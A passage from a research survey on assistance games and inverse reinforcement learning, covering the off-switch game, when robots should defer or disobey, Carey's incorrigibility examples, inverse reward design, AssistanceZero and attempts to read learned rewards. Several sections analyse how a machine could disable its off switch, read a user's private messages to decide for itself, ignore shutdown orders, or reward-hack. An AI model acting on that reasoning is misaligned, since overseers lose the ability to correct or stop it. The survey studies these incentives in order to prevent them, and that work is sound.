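In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49 and she is working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But with the robot watching, making two staples would lead it to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while making one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1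 from the robot's.

People who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to act differently than they would alone, contrary to the usual IRL assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A simulated person demonstrated a path, and a robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer the reward. Demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret than demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. In one example, the reward-collecting demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used, but real people usually don't.

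Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour can fit several rewards, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calculates how much doubt remains when an action suits two goals. For example, suppose a machine thinks a woman is equally likely to want coffee or a biscuit. If she wants coffee, walking to the kitchen is her only sensible first step, but if she wants a biscuit, it is one of two equally good first steps, because there is also a tin in the office. When the machine sees her walk to the kitchen, it should raise its probability that she wants coffee only to two thirds. She could remove the remaining doubt by holding up a cup.

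### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses an assistance game to study shutdown. A robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; propose the plan and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what the plan is worth to her.

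Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would approve the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, although nobody has programmed it to obey.

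Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad. But the person's decision must depend on what the plan is worth to her. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the argument also fails for a machine that treats its goal as settled, because it models human intervention as interference with no corrective value.

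Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident in the plan:

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a flawless person | Waiting is better if the person's error rate is below |
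|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is

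Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

Here S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to approve a plan as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. When the variance is close to zero, the gain is too, so the robot waits only if she is almost certain to agree with it.

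Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered several models of imperfect rationality and concluded that a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

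Deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't rely on making a machine as uncertain as possible, because in the same researchers' simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value for its owner. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

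They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. Suppose the robot could instead read her private messages and learn for certain whether the plan is good. That would be worth 6, whereas waiting for her decision is worth 5 if she errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot would then have a reason to disable the switch, read the messages and decide for itself.

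### When the machine has learned enough

A robot can also stop deferring because it has learned from the person's earlier decisions. Suppose she errs 10 per cent of the time, and the robot is initially 60 per cent confident that a plan is good. It waits for her decision, and she approves the plan. She is nine times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one, so her approval raises the odds that the plan is good from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 93 per cent. If the same plan comes up the next day, waiting is better only if her error rate is below about 7 per cent. Her error rate is 10 per cent, so the robot acts at once.

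If she now tries to stop the robot, the odds fall back to 1.5. The robot still estimates that the plan is worth 2 on average, so it has a reason to carry on. This calculation assumes that her errors are independent and that her wishes haven't changed. A robot that allowed for a change of mind would give more weight to her latest decision.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern over longer interactions. In its model, a person gives a series of orders, and a robot uses IRL to infer what she wants and then decides whether to obey. As its estimate improves, the robot obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

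Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model and the best possible policy does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. In the long run, people who make more mistakes gain more from a robot that can disobey. In their view, a robot that has finished learning no longer needs to defer, because it already does what the person wants.

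This reply depends on the model being correct, but people most need an off switch when the model is wrong. A robot with a wrong model may be just as confident as one with a correct model. A careful learner can stay uncertain when people's behaviour is ambiguous, but a false assumption about how people choose can make it confident in the wrong reward.

A machine can fail to follow orders when its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a passenger can take a route of 10, 15 or 20 minutes, and her car's model of her preferences includes only travel time. She orders the 15-minute route because the fastest one passes a school. The model ranks the 10-minute route highest if she dislikes travel time and the 20-minute route highest if she likes it. The 15-minute route is never the single best choice, whatever weight the model gives to travel time, so the car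 would never follow her order.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and those robots still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

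They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulation, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features without worsening those of robots with the right features.

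### Errors in the machine's own program

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that this check works only if the rest of the program is correct. If a program mistakenly treats two different actions as the same, it can seem to predict a person's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. If one of those actions is shutting down, the machine could ignore every shutdown order without detecting a problem.

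Carey's main example is a machine with a wrong sign in its reward function. A plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has the sign error and calculates the plan's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, and an order to shut down could give it information about θ. But it calculates that, whatever θ is, the plan beats both the safe alternative and shutting down, so no order can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which outweighs anything she could gain, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

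Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. For example, a machine that gives zero probability to its plan being harmful will interpret every attempt to stop it as a human error. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the machine's beliefs are correct. A machine could in principle be uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey argues that the necessary calculations would be intractable.

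An alternative is to hard-code the machine to shut down when told to. In Carey's example, this lets the person obtain an average reward of 0.9. However, a machine that accounts for the override when planning may avoid situations in which people can use it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly, and if the reward only matches its expected reward from continuing to run, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch can make it avoid the switch. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the machine has some incentive to keep, but doesn't show how to build one.

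*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. One is that it might not value learning. The off-switch theorem resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value for somebody who maximises expected value. A machine that followed a different rule might not defer. If it judged each option by its worst possible outcome, for instance, it would switch itself off rather than consult a person who might wrongly approve a plan worth −10.

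Neth also argues that even a machine that values learning might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. A person who misunderstands a plan may approve something she would hate, so a machine that expects such misunderstandings has less reason to ask her.

### Keeping doubt about a written reward

Designers can also use uncertainty when they write the reward themselves. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as inferring the true reward from the written one, the environment the designer had in mind and a set of possible rewards.

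Suppose a designer, thinking only of a warehouse, gives a delivery robot a reward of −1 for every metre it travels. The robot later works outdoors, where the shortest path crosses a flower bed. The written reward includes no penalty for this, so a robot that followed it literally would drive through the flowers. But the warehouse had no flower beds, so the designer would probably have written the same reward whether crossing one deserved no penalty or a penalty of 20 points. If the robot assigns both possibilities equal probability, the average penalty is 10, and it should accept a six-metre detour.

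The 2018 overview reports that in experiments the method reduced reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a reward without doing what the designer intended. But a robot can't be uncertain about the value of something it can't represent, such as flower beds.

### AssistanceZero

For years, assistance games could be solved only in very small examples. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

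In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft with help from an assistant that can't see the plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave almost no help. The researchers think this is because most of its early changes were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to plan ahead.

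The assistant trained with simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people act. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models. Models that assumed people choose almost optimally, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with planning.

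They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, again using simulated people. A simulated person building alone needed 245 block changes on average. The imitation assistant reduced this to 241 and built 2.9 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built 26 per cent.

In one study, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone.

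This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants, but the comparison gave AssistanceZero an advantage. The imitation assistant was trained on many examples of simulated people building alone, but it had only nine recorded sessions to learn how to assist, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

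The study measured helpfulness and didn't include an off switch. It came closest to testing deference in how the assistant responded to corrections. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. It had a reason to do so, because wrong blocks lowered the reward it shared with the participant. In one attempt to improve the standard algorithm, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own changes. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

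Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training language models this way. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant has to discover through conversation, and another language model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, since convincing the user of success wouldn't raise its score, though deceiving the judge still could.

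### Russell's position in 2026

Russell's case for uncertain machines remains influential, but in autumn 2026 he was also calling for government regulation. OpenAI had just abandoned the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

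InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that Russell considers it impossible to build machines that know exactly what people want and are perfectly aligned with them. He regrets introducing the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014, and rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. This is consistent with his argument in *Human Compatible* that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences.

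According to InternetUA, Russell also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the development of AI. He wants governments to require safety certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft. Certification could also apply to machines designed to be certain of their goals.

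## Do learned rewards explain decisions in a way that people can use?

A learned reward seems to describe directly what a machine is trying to achieve, which an inspector would want to know before certifying it. Researchers can now learn rewards in forms that people can read, but there is much less evidence that reading one helps people predict what a machine will do or notice that its goal is wrong.

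A learned reward can explain a person's decisions, such as why a doctor gave a drug, or what a machine trained on that reward is optimized to do. When the reward is inferred from patient records, it is only a hypothesis about the doctor's reasons, which can't be observed directly. Engineers can inspect and change the reward used to train a machine.

Engineers can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it states what produced the decision. Suppose a delivery robot goes around a flower bed, and its reward includes a penalty for crossing flowers. The engineers set the penalty to zero and retrain the robot. If it now drives through the flowers, the penalty explains the detour. If it still goes around, something else is enough to cause the detour, such as a penalty for soft ground. Reading the reward file cannot replace this test, because a policy can learn to pursue something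 other than its reward, as in CoinRun.

### One decision, several explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, describe a self-driving car that learns from a driver who stops for a person walking two dogs. If the recordings show nothing else that is relevant, at least four rewards fit them:

| What the reward favours stopping for | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
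|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Each reward gives a different reason for the same stop. Suppose the driver would stop for pedestrians or dogs, but the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs. "There was a pedestrian with dogs" is then a faithful explanation of why the car stopped, although it is wrong about when the driver would stop. It is also useful, because it could alert the driver to the problem before the car meets a dog without a pedestrian.

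### What doctors are trying to achieve

Medical records show what doctors did but often not what they were aiming for, so medicine is an obvious place to use IRL. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied it to decisions about sedating intensive care patients and taking them off ventilators. Asking doctors directly may give an incomplete answer. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who says that a drug is meant to raise blood pressure but leaves out a second aim, which is to keep the dose low because the drug has risks.

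The study covered how doctors treat dangerously low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The data came from 16,502 intensive care patients at one hospital between 2001 and 2012 and were divided into half-hour steps. Each treatment had five dose levels, so doctors had 25 possible actions at every step.

The method was a version of adversarial IRL. Since a policy can't be trained by trying treatments on real patients, the program simulated each treatment by finding similar patients who had received it and using what happened to them next. It also started from a policy that already imitated the doctors, which kept it close to cases in the data.

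Intensive care doctors told the researchers that they tend to think in categories, such as whether a blood pressure is acceptable or concerning. The reward function therefore uses five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate), each classed as low, medium or high. The algorithm chooses the boundaries and assigns a reward to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A penalty on non-zero rewards left only about 73 combinations with a non-negligible reward.

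The policy trained on this reward chose the same action as the doctors 64.4 per cent of the time for patients outside the training data. A policy trained on an opaque neural network reward matched the doctors 71.1 per cent of the time, and the imitation policy that both methods started from matched them 73.7 per cent of the time. Some of the lower agreement may come from using only five measurements rather than from the readable form of the reward. But the readable form makes it hard to use more measurements, because splitting all 18 that the researchers extracted into three categories each would give about 387 million combinations.

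One practising intensive care doctor then reviewed the readable reward. It favoured higher blood pressure and urine output, and he confirmed that the treatments are meant to raise both. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense if doctors act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards. In places, the reward gave more weight to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, than to blood pressure, although the treatments have little effect on creatinine.

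His doubts matched a weakness that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had themselves found. When they repeated the training, the combinations with the highest and lowest rewards stayed much the same, but the order of those in between changed. If an explanation relied on these intermediate rewards, another training run on the same records might have given a doctor a different one.

The doctor's review is evidence that the reward is plausible, but weak evidence that it is faithful. Any doctor would expect a patient with very low blood pressure to score badly, and this doctor found a sensible reason even for a boundary that surprised him. The researchers could have learned more by also showing him a reward with altered boundaries, without telling him which one came from the data. If he had found reasons for both, his approval would have been little evidence that the learned reward was faithful.

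### Explanations in terms of what would have happened

A doctor might explain a decision by describing what she expected to happen if she had chosen differently. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) defines rewards in terms of such predicted outcomes. A model predicts what would happen to the patient under each possible treatment, including side effects. IRL then infers how much weight the doctor gives to each predicted outcome, taking the patient's history into account.

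Suppose a doctor gives fluids to a certain kind of patient half the time. The model predicts that fluids would raise blood pressure by 15 points and the risk of fluid in the lungs by 5 percentage points. Under the Boltzmann rule, even odds mean that she values the benefit and the harm equally, so she seems to regard 3 points of blood pressure as worth 1 percentage point of risk. But if she expects a rise of only 10 points, she actually regards 2 points of blood pressure as worth 1 percentage point of risk.

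The explanation therefore depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to get from hospital records. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can make a helpful treatment look useless. Even perfect predictions could lead to an unfaithful explanation if the doctor's own expectations were wrong, because she based her decision on those expectations.

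### What could count as ground truth

A doctor's true reward is unknown, so the learned reward can't be checked against it. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez first tested their method on two simple simulations with known rewards, including one where a car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The method found a simple reward close to the true one. This shows that it can work when the demonstrator pursues a reward of the assumed kind.

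As *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) notes, clinical IRL assumes that doctors' behaviour reflects a coherent reward. This assumption may be wrong. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that their records combine the decisions of many people, some of whom relied on information that the data don't include. If a hospital rule requires doctors to give fluids when blood pressure falls below a certain level, IRL will also attribute the rule-writer's goal to the doctors.

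Doctors' own accounts are useful evidence, but people can forget their reasons or make up better ones afterwards. A more direct test would be to ask doctors how they would treat invented patients. If the learned reward implies that creatinine affects how much fluid doctors give, researchers could write two case descriptions that differ only in creatinine and ask doctors how much fluid they would give each patient. If the answers were the same, creatinine would not explain their decisions, even if the reward predicted the hospital's records well.

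### Showing people what a machine wants

When a machine's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the simplest explanation is a list of the weights. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) reports that Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have tested how effective simple explanations of such rewards are and how much mental effort they require. A reward represented by a neural network with millions of parameters can't be explained with a short list of weights.

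Sandy Huang and colleagues developed another way for a machine to demonstrate its goal, using carefully chosen examples of its behaviour. One version looks for critical states, where the best action is worth much more than the average one. Suppose a car on an empty road has three options worth 10, 9 and 8. The best is only 1 point above the average, so an observer learns little about the car's goal from its choice. If a child steps into the road and the options are worth 10, −50 and −50, the best is 40 points above the average, and the observer learns something important about the goal.

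People who watch such examples have to infer a reward from behaviour, as an IRL algorithm does, and face the same ambiguity. They could not tell from seeing the car brake for the child whether it would brake for a dog.

Wehner and colleagues instead show people the learned reward's scores for two courses of action. In their example, a car that drives straight ahead scores 4, and one that swerves from the same starting point scores 2. An observer can guess that the reward penalises swerving, but can't tell from one pair whether the score fell because the car swerved or because it got closer to the next lane.

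To find informative pairs, their algorithm looks for alternatives that score very differently from the original but otherwise resemble it, start at an important moment, are short and realistic, and don't repeat earlier examples. They tested it on a reward that adversarial IRL had learned in a small simulated building, where a player rescues people from a fire.

The test used a neural network in place of people. The network learned from 800 pairs, more than most people would study, and then predicted the reward for pairs it hadn't seen. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 per cent of the variation in the rewards. The network learned more from the carefully chosen pairs than from random ones, but it could use all 46 measurements of each course of action at once. Wehner and colleagues point out that people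 can consider only a few features at a time and might need different examples.

### A driving test for machines

People may not need to understand a whole reward if they can check that it leads to acceptable behaviour. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, in which an examiner checks a few important skills without testing everything the driver knows. The paper's test aims to establish that, measured by the person's reward, a machine's policy is never worse than the best policy by more than a chosen amount.

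In the simplest case, the person knows their own reward, the machine always acts optimally for its reward, and both rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Each comparison between a good action and a bad one then sets a condition on the machine's weights. Many of these conditions are redundant. If a robot values its destination above dry land, and dry land above water, the person doesn't need to ask whether it values the destination above water. In a small grid with an island, two questions were enough to verify any such robot: whether it preferred reaching its destination to wandering on land, and whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

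A test based only on the machine's actions can't give the same guarantee, because the machine might act differently the next time it is in the same state. But Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to check a rational machine for every environment with the same states and reward, if the examiner can design the two environments and see the machine's whole policy in each.

People usually can't write down their reward, so the researchers also generated tests from people's comparisons of short driving clips. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. With real people, who were the researchers themselves, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent, when guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers judged whether each reward was acceptable by looking at one drive it produced, a procedure they call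 unjustified because a reward can look fine on one drive and fail elsewhere.

Such a test gives a pass or a fail, with no explanation. It also relies on the shared list of features, so if nobody has listed cyclists, no question will check how the car treats them.

### Rewards that people can read

Engineers can require the algorithm to learn a readable reward instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Several groups have learned rewards as decision trees, which reach a score through a series of questions such as "is the blood pressure below 60?" Wehner and colleagues warn that readable forms can reduce performance, as happened with the intensive care reward.

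Converting an opaque reward into a readable one may not work either. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to summarise their neural network's reward with a decision tree that had up to 243 outcomes. The tree's typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, where guessing zero for every patient would give an error of at most 1.

Computer code can express more complicated rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rewards as short Python programs. The model writes several candidate programs from examples of expert and random behaviour. A search procedure scores them by how well they separate expert behaviour from the rest, then prompts the model to revise them using the cases they got wrong. It keeps the best programs and repeats these steps. In some tasks, a policy also trains on the best program, and the policy's behaviour provides new examples of what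 the reward should not favour.

The researchers used four simulated robots to compare policies trained on these programs with two methods that use neural networks. The ranges give the average results with two language models.

| Robot | Code | Adversarial IRL | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,106 to 2,143 | 2,028 | 2,056 | 2,212 |
| Walker | 2,072 to 2,229 | 2,108 | 1,982 | 2,675 |
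| Ant | 5,707 to 6,085 | 4,308 | 5,521 | 6,239 |
| Humanoid | 5,809 to 5,921 | 6,512 | 6,521 | 6,455 |

Making the rewards readable therefore did not clearly worsen results for the first three robots, but it did for the humanoid, which has many more measurements. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had difficulty reasoning about such long lists of numbers. They also consider neural networks better suited to raw images.

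In simple maze tasks, reward code learned from 8 demonstrations per task generally did as well as or better than GAIL with 2,000. The code had an advantage because it was given the maze as a grid of labelled objects, while GAIL was given pictures. In one task the researchers invented, which involved opening a matching door, the code led to success 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward.

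A program states the reward faithfully because the policy trains on it, but people may still misunderstand it. A function called "distance to goal" may calculate something slightly different, and a reader who trusts the name will miss the error. Sapora and colleagues measured how well the programs trained policies and how often the search reused parts of them, but not how well people understood them.

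Even someone who reads a reward correctly may not foresee its consequences. Tien and colleagues' robot arm spun because its reward included a small bonus for joint speed, which a reader could easily have dismissed in a list of weights. Wiliński and colleagues did use PARED's readable weights to explain why a language model's answers kept getting longer, but they already knew what had gone wrong and where to look.

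Wehner and colleagues cite a study by Michaud and colleagues that comes closer to an audit. Michaud's team used maps of which inputs affected a learned reward to look for flaws, then altered the inputs by hand to confirm what they found. This shows that specialists can find faults in an opaque reward. It remains unclear whether readable rewards would let non-specialists find faults that nobody had pointed out to them.

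### Correcting a reward through its explanation

If people can recognise a bad explanation, a machine can learn from their objections. Mahmud and colleagues propose a method in which a machine first learns a range of possible rewards from ranked examples of behaviour. It then explains its most likely reward in situations that a tester chooses. If the tester rejects an explanation, the machine gives another based on a different possible reward, and the tester picks the better of the two. The machine then rules out rewards that don't fit the tester's choices.

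A follow-up by the same researchers, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), shows what a tester might see. In the explanation for a person with dogs, the person has a weight of 0.25, the dogs 0.15, the combination 0.5 and other objects 0.1. A tester who thinks that dogs matter in their own right can object to their low weight. By doing so, the tester corrects the car's behaviour towards a lone dog, although neither the recordings nor the test included one.

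For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single fully correct explanation from the tester is enough to identify it. But that explanation is the list of weights, so a tester who can provide it has written the reward by hand, which IRL was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing between two explanations is easier. If the explanations were random, each choice would rule out half of the remaining rewards on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not be random enough for this.

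The method was tested in five simulated tasks whose training data left out or disguised something important. Adding more data from the same source stopped helping after a while. The table compares the average true reward under three conditions: no feedback on explanations, feedback on explanations that show whether each feature counts for or against a state, and feedback on saliency maps, which show only how much each feature matters.

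| Task | No feedback | For or against | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

In the dog task, the car performed much worse with feedback on saliency maps than with no feedback. The maps correctly showed that dogs were important, but not whether the reward favoured hitting them or stopping for them. Both rewards give dogs equal importance, so a tester could approve the explanation of either.

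These results also depend on a tester who always judges correctly, and Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. Real testers might approve an explanation because it sounds reasonable, or disagree with each other about how much a dog should count.

### A robot that explains what it doesn't know

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu tested explanations on people, but their robot explains its uncertainty rather than its reward. For example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table may concentrate on keeping the cup upright, and so pass a laptop at 20 centimetres one time and 60 the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

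Merker and colleagues describe this with a separate β for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how closely they attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the behaviour. If the product is zero, the person may have ignored a feature they care about, or may not care about it.

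The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to what they show about the laptop and less to what they show about everything else.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either only asked for more demonstrations, first showed the behaviour it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale with a full range of 1. The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its behaviour.

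The difference was statistically significant, but it came mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature helped mainly because the robot could then assume what people had been attending to.

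People did understand the explanation. They usually said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot often misjudged what it needed to learn. But the explanation didn't significantly reduce their workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some liked having a specific path to correct.

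The robot's explanation was always right because the researchers had chosen the feature in advance. They had also told participants that all four features mattered. The study therefore didn't test what happens when a robot asks about the wrong feature, or when a person doesn't care about the feature it names.

### What tests with people have measured

Human studies so far most clearly support a modest use of explanations, directing a teacher's attention to something the machine hasn't learned. A teacher can respond to "I am uncertain about the laptop" without understanding the rest of the reward. Someone checking the reward for errors has a harder task, because the machine may have low uncertainty about something it has got wrong and so not flag it.

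The intensive care doctor's review was closer to an inspection, but he was judging whether a reward sounded right and did not have to use it to predict a decision. Researchers could test prediction by giving one group a machine's actual reward, another a believable but false one, and a third only recordings of the machine's behaviour. Everyone would then predict what the machine would do in an unfamiliar situation and say how sure they were. If people with the false reward were as sure as those with the real one, a readable reward could make an inspection less safe, because the inspectors would stop looking for errors.

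## Can the method reveal what a language model has been trained to pursue?

Companies that build chatbots generally don't publish the rewards they use to train them, and a chatbot may have learned something different from what its reward was meant to teach. Several groups have therefore tried to infer a reward from a language model's answers. They can roughly recover a single reward that they chose themselves and used to train a small or medium-sized model, but they haven't shown that the method can find an objective they didn't already know.

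### Comparing a model before and after training

Three of the studies follow much the same steps:

1. Choose a known reward, such as the score from a program that detects toxic language.
2. Train a language model on it with RLHF.
3. Collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after this training.
4. Fit a reward that scores the later answers above the earlier ones.
5. Compare the fitted reward with the known one, and train a fresh copy of the original model on it to see whether the copy behaves like the first trained model.

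If RLHF works perfectly, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

P_after(y | x) ∝ P_before(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / k)

where R is the reward and k is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. This is the Boltzmann rule with the original model's habits built in. Suppose a model gives a long answer to some question half the time before training and 80 per cent of the time afterwards. The odds of a long answer have risen from 1 to 4, so the reward for a long answer must exceed the reward for a short one by k ln 4, or about 1.39k.

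Treating a whole answer as a single choice avoids the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. With enough answers of every kind, only the scale of the reward and a constant for each prompt remain undetermined.

But the calculation works whatever caused the model to change. If the developers had fine-tuned the model to copy long answers instead of using a reward, the odds could have risen by the same amount, and the formula would still give 1.39k. The researchers know that a reward caused the change because they used one, but an outsider who fitted a reward to a commercial model's answers would not know this.

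### Two small models and a toxicity detector

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) studied two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier. The fitted reward was a weighted sum of the features in a model's internal representation of a text. The algorithm adjusted the weights until non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text in a pair scored higher.

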